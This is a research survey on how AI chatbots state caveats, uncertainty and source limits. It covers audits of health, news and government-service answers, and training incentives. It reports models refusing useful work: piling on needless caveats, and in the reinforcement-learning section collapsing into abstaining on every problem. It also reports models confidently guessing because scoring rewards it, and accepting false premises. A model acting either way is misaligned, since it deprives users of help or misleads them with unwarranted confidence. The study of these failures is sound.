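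Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models puts more weight on judging the content of sources. Anthropic asks Claude to trust a well-established tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and to be sceptical of low-quality websites. It also asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than the evidence justifies, even if this conflicts with the position of an official body. That is a sound aim for factual questions, but it can't apply to a filing deadline that the official body sets. Like OpenAI, Anthropic counts unnecessary caveats as a failing.

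*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action, in contrast to the constitution's emphasis on character. Mowshowitz finds the October revision similar in practice to what came before. The main complaint is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. A difficult case for caveats would be one where an expert and a beginner ask the same question but need different caveats.

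These documents describe the companies' aims. OpenAI acknowledged in October that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that the company uses to measure how closely its models follow the Spec.

### Few caveats and two refusals

In February 2025, researchers asked five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok) 50 health questions each, covering cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) reports that half of the 250 answers were problematic, meaning that they could plausibly lead a layperson to harm or ineffective treatment. The researchers rated 30% of all answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly so.

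The chatbots answered with consistent confidence and few caveats. The only two refusals came from Meta AI, on questions about anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments.

The small number of refusals is probably not the main problem, because the questions had answers based on clear evidence and refusing most of them would also have been a failure. Many of the questions drew on common misinformation, and for those the right response was often to correct the premise. Open-ended questions, which typically called for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. Someone who asks which supplements cure arthritis assumes that some do, and a chatbot that answers with a list accepts that assumption.

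A caveat at the end of such a list wouldn't have fixed it. The graders also looked for false balance, which means presenting scientific and unscientific claims as equally credible. Careless hedging can cause this, for example when a reply says that "some practitioners recommend" a useless treatment "while others are more cautious".

The researchers wrote their questions to push the models towards bad advice, and they acknowledge that this may have made such advice seem more common than it is. The chatbots have also changed a great deal since early 2025. The test is therefore better evidence that a chatbot can be wrong without changing its tone than of how often today's chatbots are wrong.

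### Do hedging words track a model's confidence?

A hedge such as "perhaps" helps the reader only if the model uses it when it is less sure. People and models may attach different meanings to the word, but this needn't matter if each model uses it consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions to see whether they use hedges consistently, in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*

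They measured a model's confidence by asking the same question repeatedly. For a sentence $s$ in the original reply and $K$ further replies,

$$\text{conf}(s) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of further replies that contradict } s}{K}$$

If three of ten further replies contradict a sentence, the model's confidence in that sentence is 70%. For one model and one set of questions, the meaning of a hedge is the average confidence of all the sentences that contain it. The researchers also treated the absence of a hedge as a marker.

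The first two result columns below show, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far a hedge's average meaning was from the model's confidence in new sentences. The last two show how closely the ranking of hedges from least to most confident matched from one set of questions to another, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation.

| Model | Error, same question set | Error, other question sets | Ranking agreement | Ranking agreement, hedged sentences only |
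|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Hedges kept their meaning fairly well within one kind of question but less well across kinds, where GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Different hedges also had similar meanings on average, even though the models' confidence in individual sentences usually ranged from 0 to 1.

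The drop in the last column is the most useful result for readers. For most models, much of the stable ranking came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences, so a reader can learn something from whether a model hedges, but not much from whether it uses "possibly" or "probably". The small Qwen3-1.7B was an exception, and the reason isn't obvious.

Confidence in this study means consistency, so a confident answer can still be wrong. A model that learned the 2011 vitamin D guideline thoroughly may give the old dose ten times out of ten. The prompt also told models to hedge when uncertain, an instruction ordinary users don't give.

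A related experiment avoided the problem of measuring confidence by giving models the numbers. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) simulated forecasts, such as the chance of a flood, and asked nine models to pick one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how certain the forecast was. For example, two forecasts might both give a 65% chance of flooding, but one that is accurate to within 1.5 percentage points is more certain than one that is accurate to within 7.

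The researchers drew each forecast from a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability, with parameters

$$\alpha = m(k-2) + 1, \qquad \beta = (1-m)(k-2) + 1$$

Here $m$ is the most probable value and $k$ acts like a sample size, so a larger $k$ gives a narrower spread. The two flood forecasts above both have $m = 0.65$, with $k = 50$ and $k = 950$.

The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same forecast again. But their phrases often didn't follow the order of the numbers, and a model might use a stronger phrase for a smaller chance. The models did markedly worse on certainty than on likelihood. The setting of the forecast, such as cancer or a restaurant recommendation, also affected which phrase they chose. When the researchers supplied $m$ and $k$ directly, the setting mattered less but the poor calibration remained, which suggests that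 the difficulty lies in turning numbers into words.

The scoring method may explain part of the low score for certainty. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues offered seven phrases, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain", and penalized models that left some unused. Even the vaguest forecasts were fairly precise, so a sensible model might never have called one "completely uncertain". Most of the nine models were also small, although GPT-5.4 was among them.

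Experts have trouble with the same distinction. In 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer put processed meat in its top category of carcinogens. The category reflects how sure the agency is that something causes cancer, but many people were alarmed because they thought it measured how much cancer processed meat causes. An AI answer about bacon should state both how certain the link to cancer is and how large the risk is.

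An answer should rely less on adjectives to state its limits. "The trials used 400 to 3,333 IU a day, and the panel could not identify a best dose" gives the reader more information than "the best dose is somewhat uncertain". Many people, including some doctors, misinterpret numbers, so an answer can give the number and then explain it in words.

### How do readers respond?

*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on whether hedges change what people do. In it, 404 people answered medical questions, some with replies from a fictional AI search engine. When the replies began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people trusted the system less, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically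 significant.

That result poses a problem when experts haven't settled a question. The impersonal wording is then the accurate one, because the evidence is inconclusive and a better-informed system couldn't settle the question either. Saying who disagrees, and about what, might have more effect than either phrase, but the experiment didn't test that.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers rewrote the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people's estimates moved closer to the model's, and people got better at telling right answers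 from wrong ones.

Both experiments concern expressions of confidence, so they are only indirect evidence about how to state limits on the place, date or population an answer covers. But they show that readers respond to wording, and that the same information can help or hurt depending on how much text surrounds it.

Links are a weak substitute for stating a limit. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports on a representative UK survey that the polling company Ipsos conducted for a publishers' association. The survey asked people whether they would click on at least one media link in a reply.

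| Product | Would click at least one link |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26% |
| Google search with an AI Overview | 34% |
| Google's AI Mode | 37% |

These are stated intentions and may differ from what people do. The publishers also have an interest in the result, because they lose money when readers don't click. Even so, if nearly three-quarters of ChatGPT users don't expect to open any links, those users will not see a condition that appears only on the linked page.

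### The case against caveats

A good deal of evidence supports critics of caveats. Caveats make replies longer, and Steyvers and colleagues found that longer replies can give users unwarranted confidence. Users also dislike caveats. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant, then a standard ChatGPT model, partly to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and said the change reflected user feedback. Readers also learn to skip warnings that appear in every reply.

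Some arithmetic shows why they are right to. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| Answers with a caveat | Share wrong, with caveat | Share wrong, without |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 20% | – |
| 72 right and 20 wrong | 22% | 0% |
| 16 right and 12 wrong | 43% | 11% |

A caveat on every answer gives the reader no new information, since the reader already knew that one answer in five was wrong. The second system marks every wrong answer, but its caveat raises the chance of an error by only two percentage points, so it is nearly useless as a reason to check. The third system leaves eight wrong answers unmarked, but its caveat is informative because a marked answer is about four times as likely to be wrong as an unmarked one. Excessive hedging therefore harms readers even if each hedge is true.

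This argument applies to expressions of doubt, but it has much less force against a scope limit, which changes the claim itself. "NHS prescriptions are free" is false for many people, but adding "in Wales" makes it true for nearly all the patients it describes. A reader can't skip the limit without skipping part of the answer. Cutting caveats is a good aim as long as the developer cuts the generic ones first. A measure that counted all caveats alike would reward a model for dropping "in Wales" as much as for dropping "please consult a professional".

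The objection about blame is harder to answer. A company that puts "AI can make mistakes" under every reply can point to the warning when a reply is bad, but it has left the checking to a user who may be unable to do it. Advice to consult a lawyer has the same weakness. Taranukhin and Shwartz cite a 2022 study by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States. In that study, low-income Americans got no legal help or too little for 92% of their civil legal problems, and for many of them the chatbot's reply is the only legal advice they get.

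Specific limits make it harder for a provider to excuse a wrong answer, because someone can check the answer against them. If a reply states that it covers Welsh rules as of December 2026 and gets those rules wrong, the error is plain. Taranukhin and Shwartz's veto applies the same idea to grading.

Specific limits can also mislead readers in ways that generic ones can't. A system might search in December 2026, find a page last updated in 2019, and write "as of December 2026" above the result. Omitting the date would be safer, because the reader might then ask how old the information is. The system should give the latest date for which the source supports the claim, which it can do only if it has kept track of when each source was current.

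## Do the errors come from poor sources or from misreading good ones?

A chatbot that gives a voter the wrong registration deadline may have found an outdated page, or it may have found the current page and misread it. Better sources could prevent the first mistake but would do little to prevent the second. Audits of chatbots and search engines give some idea of how often each happens, but the results depend heavily on how the researchers chose their questions.

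*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is an early study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters graded about 3,000 replies to news questions by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the replies. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. The journalists graded the finished replies, so the results don't show whether an error came from a poor source or from misreading a good one.

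### Six chatbots and 2,100 news questions

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tried to trace wrong answers to their causes. For 14 days in February 2026, they collected the top stories from six BBC services (English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish). A Gemini model turned the stories into 25 multiple-choice questions per service per day, or 2,100 in all. Six chatbots with web search then answered them.

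The questions were about details, such as which city hosted a round of peace talks or when a Turkish district split from its neighbour. The four wrong options for each question were plausible, so a chatbot that found a different article on the same subject could easily choose one of them. The last two columns of the table come from a separate test that used questions with false premises.

| Chatbot | Correct, ordinary questions | Noticed a false premise | Correct, false-premise questions |
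|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 36% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | – | – |

Much of this accuracy comes from web search. On the English-language questions, the chatbots scored 89% to 97% with search and 51% to 61% without it, compared with 20% for guessing.

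The multiple-choice format also raised accuracy. On one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions with and without answer options, and accuracy was 86.9% with the options and about 71% without them. When given options, a chatbot can rule out wrong answers and doesn't have to write its own. The researchers therefore treat the multiple-choice scores as an upper limit.

All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, with an average accuracy of 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other services. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, but their searches often led to English pages, and they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, gives an example. A BBC Hindi article put the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%. One chatbot found an English-language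 industry site that put it at 10–12%, and answered 10%.

Part of the gap may come from the test itself. The researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English results. BBC Hindi also publishes more local, transport and education stories, and the chatbots did worse on those topics in every language.

### What caused the wrong answers?

Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause.

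| Cause | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| The search found too little relevant material (retrieval failure) | 38.8% |
| The search found a related source with different details (source divergence) | 32.7% |
| The reply was in the wrong format | 9.2% |
| The model preferred its own reasoning to the source | 8.2% |
| The model attached a fact to the wrong person, organization or place | 4.5% |
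| The model misread the right source | 3.3% |
| The model confused dates | 1.8% |
| The model dropped or misapplied a qualifier | 1.5% |

The first two rows add up to 71.5%, and Suzgun and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is retrieval rather than reasoning. If better data and search removed all of these errors and no others took their place, the overall error rate would fall from 11.9% to

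$$0.119 \times (1 - 0.715) \approx 0.034$$

Accuracy would then rise from 88.1% to about 96.6%. This is a best case, because some chatbots would presumably misread the right article even after finding it. The classification is also uncertain. All three models gave the same cause for only 54.5% of the errors, and for 9.4% each gave a different cause, so a fixed rule determined the cause.

Source divergence is also a strange kind of error. In the sailors example, the chatbot found a real page on the right subject and reported a figure from it. That figure conflicts with the BBC's, perhaps because the two sources cover different groups or years. The study counted the BBC's figure as correct because the question came from the BBC. A reader who wanted to know the Indian share would be best served by seeing both figures and their sources.

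Sometimes the chatbot's answer was arguably better than the official one. An article gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles (about 4,023 km). The usual figure is 4,096 km, and a chatbot that used it could be marked wrong. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge a few ambiguous questions like this. They don't report how many of the 490 source-divergence errors were conflicts between two defensible sources, so the share of errors that better retrieval could fix may be well below 71.5%.

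### Questions with a false detail

The false-premise test produced different results. Over four days, the researchers changed one detail in questions about English-language stories and added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". In one question, they asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the Heritage Foundation said the White House had started or completed. The 53% figure in the article actually came from the Center for Progressive Reform.

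A chatbot that chooses 53% has probably found the right figure but overlooked who supplied it. Reading more and better pages wouldn't prevent that mistake. GPT-5 accepted the false detail in 64% of the questions, though it answered 88% of the ordinary English questions correctly over the same four days.

Noticing the false detail did not guarantee a correct answer either. Claude noticed it 78% of the time but answered only 46% of the questions correctly, much like the reasoning models that mention missing information and then answer anyway. Grok often reached the right answer without pointing out the mistake. Its score therefore overstates how much it helps users, who may go on believing the false detail.

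Each chatbot answered only 100 of these questions, all in English and written to mislead. The results show that a high score on well-formed questions can hide a weakness, but they don't measure how often ordinary users run into it.

### Checking AI Overviews against their own links

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) instead started with finished answers and checked them against the pages they cited. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they entered 55,393 trending searches into Google, and 7,583 of these produced an AI Overview. A language model split the overviews into short claims and compared 98,020 of them with the text of the cited pages.

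| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages contradict one another about it | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

The last three categories make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. An "omitted" claim is one that the overview makes but the cited pages don't mention. For example, one overview said that tickets for the Coachella music festival were available on AXS, a ticketing site, but the cited pages mentioned only other sellers. An omitted claim can be true. It may come from the model's memory or from a page that the overview didn't cite.

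The true rate of unsupported claims is probably below 11.0%. The researchers didn't collect text from social media and video sites, which accounted for about 14% of the links. If those sites supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts were also wrongly flagged as unsupported because the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

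The overviews' sources were reasonably good. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the cited sites averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the ordinary links on the first page of results, half of which led to social media and similar sites. But the first three ordinary links, which people are more likely to look at, were slightly more credible than the overviews' sources.

Xu and colleagues conclude that how accurately overviews report their sources is largely independent of the quality of those sources, but they give no figure for the relationship. Their results by topic suggest a modest link. The five topics with the best-supported claims, including health and science, had above-average source scores, while shopping and education were below average on both measures. But topics differ in many other ways, and some of these samples were small.

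### Do better citations make health answers better?

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues tested the relationship more directly in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). In September 2026, they entered 3,611 health questions into Google and got an AI Overview for 96.4% of them. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians listed what a good reply to each question should contain and avoid.

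A small checking model compared the overviews with their cited pages. After correcting for the model's tendency to be too strict, the researchers estimated that the pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements, with a margin of error of about 12 points. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of its cited pages advised.

Another model, GPT-4.1, then graded the overviews against the physicians' lists. The table shows how closely those grades were related to the sources, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect relationship).

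| Compared with the grade for accuracy and completeness | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Share of statements that the cited pages supported | 0.01 |
| Quality of the cited pages, mainly authorship, dates and disclosure | −0.05 |
| Quality of the cited pages, mainly expert or official status | 0.10 |

Overviews that cited nothing also scored about as well as those with links. This may be because the model answers largely from memory and the system adds links afterwards. If so, better pages would improve the links more than the answers. Agnoli and colleagues could not test this because they had no version of the overviews without search. Their measures of source quality are also crude, since a page can name its author and list its references and still be wrong.

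Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims, compared with 56.7% in the HealthBench study. The two teams used different checking models and very different questions. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, which are mostly short, while HealthBench questions are often long and include details about a patient. Support in the HealthBench study also fell as the questions became more complex.

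### Why the audits point in different directions

The news audit attributes most errors to retrieval, while the first audit of AI Overviews found many claims that didn't match their own sources. Much of the difference comes from what each audit's design can count as an error.

| What the system does | News audit | AI Overviews audit |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a figure accurately from a different article | Wrong | Supported |
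| Adds a true fact from memory that no cited page mentions | Correct | Unsupported |
| Misreads a number on the right page | Wrong | Unsupported |
| Leaves out an exception that the reader needs | Usually not counted | Not counted |

Each news question came from one known article and had one expected answer, so the researchers had decided which source was right before any chatbot ran a search. If a chatbot relied on another source, its answer was likely to be counted as a retrieval error. This design makes the study more likely to attribute errors to retrieval than to misreading.

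A chatbot that only has to choose a letter also has little opportunity to misreport a source, so the 1.5% for qualifiers doesn't measure how often chatbots drop them in written replies. Some of the questions were also missing qualifiers that were in the articles. For example, one article had "more than 34%", but the expected answer was "34%".

The AI Overviews audit has the opposite bias. It can find misreadings of the cited pages but not a poor choice of pages, because it doesn't check whether the pages themselves are right. For example, an overview that recommended the 2011 vitamin D dose to everyone would pass if it linked to a page that did the same.

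Neither design detects omissions well, but the physicians' lists in HealthBench do count them. Google's overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Even among the lost accuracy points, 89% were for missing content and 11% for false statements. OpenAI designed the lists for longer replies than the overviews, which probably lowered the overviews' scores. The grades also don't show whether the missing advice was on the cited pages, so they can't distinguish a failed search from careless writing.

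Together, the audits suggest that better data helps most when the answer can't have been in the model's training data. This was true of questions about that morning's news, where switching off search lowered the chatbots' scores by 31 to 46 points. Much medical advice has been in textbooks for years, and the quality of the cited pages hardly affected the grades for medical answers. Better data may help more with recent changes to medical advice, such as the 2024 vitamin D guideline.

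### Can curated evidence fix the problem?

The result most optimistic about better data comes from political fact-checking. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to rate more than 6,000 claims on the six-point scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", used by the American fact-checking organization PolitiFact. They scored the models with macro F1, which gives each of the six ratings equal weight and has a maximum of 1.

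Ordinary models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 from memory. The researchers also gave models summaries of PolitiFact articles from a curated database, which raised scores by 233% on average. The best model, GPT-4o, reached 0.90 with the summaries. In models built for reasoning, the reasoning raised scores by only 0.06 on average.

The increase is less impressive because each summary ended with PolitiFact's own verdict. The summary for the claim being checked was among those supplied 96% to 98% of the time, so a model could score well by finding it and copying the verdict. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that models can use a correct answer when given one. Repeating the test without the verdicts would show how well models weigh the evidence.

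The 233% figure also mostly reflects comparisons with models that had no search. Web search alone raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, and adding the summaries raised it by another 0.16. Google's search-enabled models scored lower than the same models without search and rarely cited anything. Search tools therefore vary widely, and curated summaries help less when the search tool is already good.

A curated collection also covers only what its editors have already examined, so a false story that appeared this morning has no PolitiFact article yet. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary by Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, notes that most of the claims were older than the test and that models may do worse on breaking news.

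Pointing models to the right sources and tools did not improve their results in an Urban Institute evaluation of questions about American education and workforce data (republished by Giving Compass). The models also answered different questions from the ones people had asked. For example, a model with a correct table of graduation rates might look up enrolment instead.

### Labels for date, place and status

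Publishers can also label existing documents to make them harder to misuse. The table shows labels that would have helped with the 2011 vitamin D guideline.

| Label | Entry for the 2011 guideline | Mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Issued by | Endocrine Society | Treating the university that hosts a copy as the author |
| Date of issue | 2011 | Dating the advice by when somebody uploaded the copy |
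| Applies to | Patients at risk of deficiency | Giving the larger dose to a healthy adult |
| Status | Replaced in 2024 | Presenting the old advice as current |

Every chunk of the document needs each label, because splitting the text can cut off a label that appears only at the top of the first page. Ranking or filtering documents by label is up to the system's designers, but they can't filter by status unless someone has recorded it.

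Status is the hardest label to maintain because it changes after publication. Someone has to update the old document's label when a new document replaces it, and a publisher usually can't edit copies on other websites. If a later statute repeals an earlier one only by implication, the earlier statute's correct label may be unclear until a court decides.

The Chancery Lane Project (2026), which publishes climate-related contract clauses, added each clause's jurisdiction, practice area and maintenance status to the page text on its website. It had first considered JSON-LD, a format for describing a page in its underlying code, but AI tools that search the web typically read the displayed page instead. The organization tested AI tools on its content in January 2026, before the changes, and again in April. The tools may have improved in those three months, so a fair test also needs a comparison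 group of unchanged pages.

Labels for place and date should be especially useful for voting rules, which differ between American states and change between elections. They would help a chatbot avoid giving last year's deadline or another state's.

### Removing copies without losing new editions

Repeated text can make models switch away from a better source, so removing copies is an obvious remedy. Exact copies are easy to find, but it is harder to tell reworded copies from new editions, because a new edition can look more like the original than a reworded copy does.

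A common method compares short sequences of words. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of five-word sequences in two pages, their similarity is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is the number of sequences that both pages contain divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose a 200-word page on a tax allowance has 196 different sequences. The tax office updates a single figure, which changes five of them. The old and new pages then share 191 sequences out of 201, so their similarity is 95%.

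If a blogger copies the old page and replaces every tenth word with a synonym, 100 sequences change. The blog and the old page then share only 96 of their combined 296 sequences, a similarity of 32%. A filter that removes pages with more than 90% similarity would delete one of the two official pages, perhaps the new one, and keep the blog.

A safer filter would compare dates, places and numbers before deleting anything, and keep both pages if they differ in any of these. It would then link the new edition to the old one. For the blog, it would need to find the page the blogger copied, which is harder when the blogger doesn't mention it.

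Governments have this problem on their own websites. The UK's Department for Business and Trade, or DBT (2026), reports that AI tools are picking up outdated information from GOV.UK, which had 700,000 published pages in February 2024 and has grown substantially since. Deleting every old page would leave people checking a past tax return without the rules for that year. Old rules that people may still need should stay online with a clear date and status.

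### Official pages written for machines

Another proposal is to write official pages with AI systems in mind. The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, has tested how well models answer questions about public services. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn 2,781 GOV.UK pages into 22,066 questions with expected answers, then tested 11 models.

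Many answers were correct, but some were badly wrong. The Open Data Institute reports that Qwen3-32B wrongly told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland. The same model gave a small charity the standard deadline for a personal tax return without asking about its legal form, which determines the return it must file and when. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the models rarely said that they didn't know an answer.

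These results don't show that GOV.UK is badly written. Majithia and colleagues note that experts regard it as one of the most accessible government websites in the world. The test compared models' answers only with the existing pages, so it can't show whether rewriting them would help. A direct test would give the same model the same questions with the old page and then with a rewritten one.

There is better evidence that clear descriptions of datasets help. In *Open data infrastructure in the age of generative AI* (2026), the Open Data Institute reports a test with about 20,000 queries for 7,000 datasets from the European Union's data portal. Models without retrieval could not do the task, while RAG systems did better, provided the datasets had good metadata, meaning descriptions of what they contain. Many British datasets may not be ready for such systems. *UK public data 'not yet usable'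 for AI* (Horton, 2026) reports that the institute's prototype library of more than 100,000 public datasets exposed gaps in their quality and accessibility.

A good page doesn't help an AI system that isn't allowed to read it. The BBC restricts AI companies' automated access to its website and has threatened legal action against one that used its content without permission. In the news audit, Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its replies, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude in none. Suzgun and colleagues think these differences may reflect legal compliance as much as search quality. For publishers like the BBC, licensing content to AI companies could therefore matter more than making pages cleaner.

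### What clean data cannot fix

Even if every vitamin D guideline were accurately labeled and nobody had posted a stray copy, the experts would still disagree about whether a healthy adult in Prague should have a blood test. A curator who removed one side's guideline would make the collection more consistent but hide a disagreement the patient might want to discuss with a doctor.

Even good sources don't include facts about the user. GOV.UK can explain the tax rules for every type of charity, but the chatbot still has to ask which type the user is asking about.

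Errors also arise after the system has found the right text in a good source, because the model can drop a condition or make a tentative claim sound definite as it writes.

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, still makes errors even though it draws only on guidance published on GOV.UK. According to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026), its accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%, which the team credits to its data scientists and better AI models. When a reply fails, it is often because the assistant answered only part of the question.

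## What can training change?

Language models still make errors as they write, even when their sources are clean, so developers also try to change the model itself. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further, either on examples of good replies or by reinforcement learning, where the model tries many answers, each answer gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The result depends on which answers score well, and the usual scoring methods favour guessing.

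### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam. If a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, then an answer with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average. To maximize its expected score, a model should therefore answer even if it is only 1% sure.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1, then answering beats declining when

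$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad p > t$$

With $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 60% sure then expects $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points from answering, so it should decline. (The 2025 paper lists this penalty as 2, which doesn't match its own formula.)

| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
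| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

Giving $t$ points for declining and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. If $t = 0.75$, the model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 points by answering and get 0.75 by declining.

Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still outscores "I don't know" when the search finds nothing conclusive. A reply that asks a tenant which country they live in also scores zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Human raters can also encourage guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and models trained to imitate their ratings learn the same preference.

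Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how scoring affects the appeal of a simple safeguard. The model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. The table shows GPT-5's average score on 4,326 short factual questions.

| | Errors cost 0 | Errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring not stated, no safeguard | 0.49 | 0.05 |
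| Scoring not stated, safeguard | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Scoring stated in the question, no safeguard | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Scoring stated in the question, safeguard | 0.51 | 0.30 |

The first two rows show the problem. The safeguard prevents many errors but lowers accuracy by seven points, so a developer competing on accuracy has a reason to leave it out. When the question states the scoring, the safeguard helps in both columns. (If errors cost nothing, it then picks the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.)

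However, telling the models how they would be scored did not make them cautious enough. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four models tested scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. The researchers changed only the prompts and did not retrain any model, so the experiment shows which behaviour the scores favour but not what training on those scores would produce.

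Cleaner training text would not remove the need for models to decline some questions. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for facts that follow no pattern, a model trained only to predict text will have an error rate of at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if all its training text was true. Later training can teach it to decline such questions.

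### The trap of always abstaining

The obvious remedy is to give partial credit for abstaining during reinforcement learning. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, show that this can go badly wrong. They gave 1 point for success, $c$ points for a safe fallback such as "I don't know", and 0 for an error. Standard training then maximizes

$$J = p_S + c\,p_F$$

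where $p_S$ and $p_F$ are the probabilities of success and fallback.

Suppose the reward for abstaining, $c$, is 0.4 and the model can solve only a fifth of its problems at the start. Answering everything earns 0.2 points on average, while abstaining on everything earns 0.4, so the quickest way to improve the score is to abstain more. In principle the model could later learn to solve the easier problems and abstain on the rest, but by then it may have mostly stopped answering. Reinforcement learning works by comparing attempts, so it provides little training signal when nearly all of them are abstentions.

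Arora and colleagues prove that the learning signal shrinks towards zero as any one outcome becomes certain. In a maze task with a hard goal and an easily reached safe square, a small network trained in the standard way stopped heading for the goal whenever the safe square was worth 0.3 points or more. When it was worth 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square. A 1.7-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics with $c = 0.4$ also ended up abstaining on every training problem.

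Their method, GracefulRL, maximizes a different quantity:

$$J_G = (1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E)$$

where $p_E$ is the probability of an error. The first term falls without limit as success becomes rare, so a model that always abstains still has a strong reason to try.

A simplified model with one adjustable number for each of the three outcomes shows the difference. Suppose it abstains 98% of the time, succeeds 1% and errs 1%, with $c = 0.4$. As the number for success increases, the standard objective rises at a rate of about 0.006 and the new one at about 0.59, so the push towards success is roughly a hundred times stronger under the new objective.

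The new objective still needs some successes to learn from. In the maze, with $c = 0.8$, GracefulRL also collapsed into always choosing the safe square when it used 16 or 32 attempts per update, but not when it used 64.

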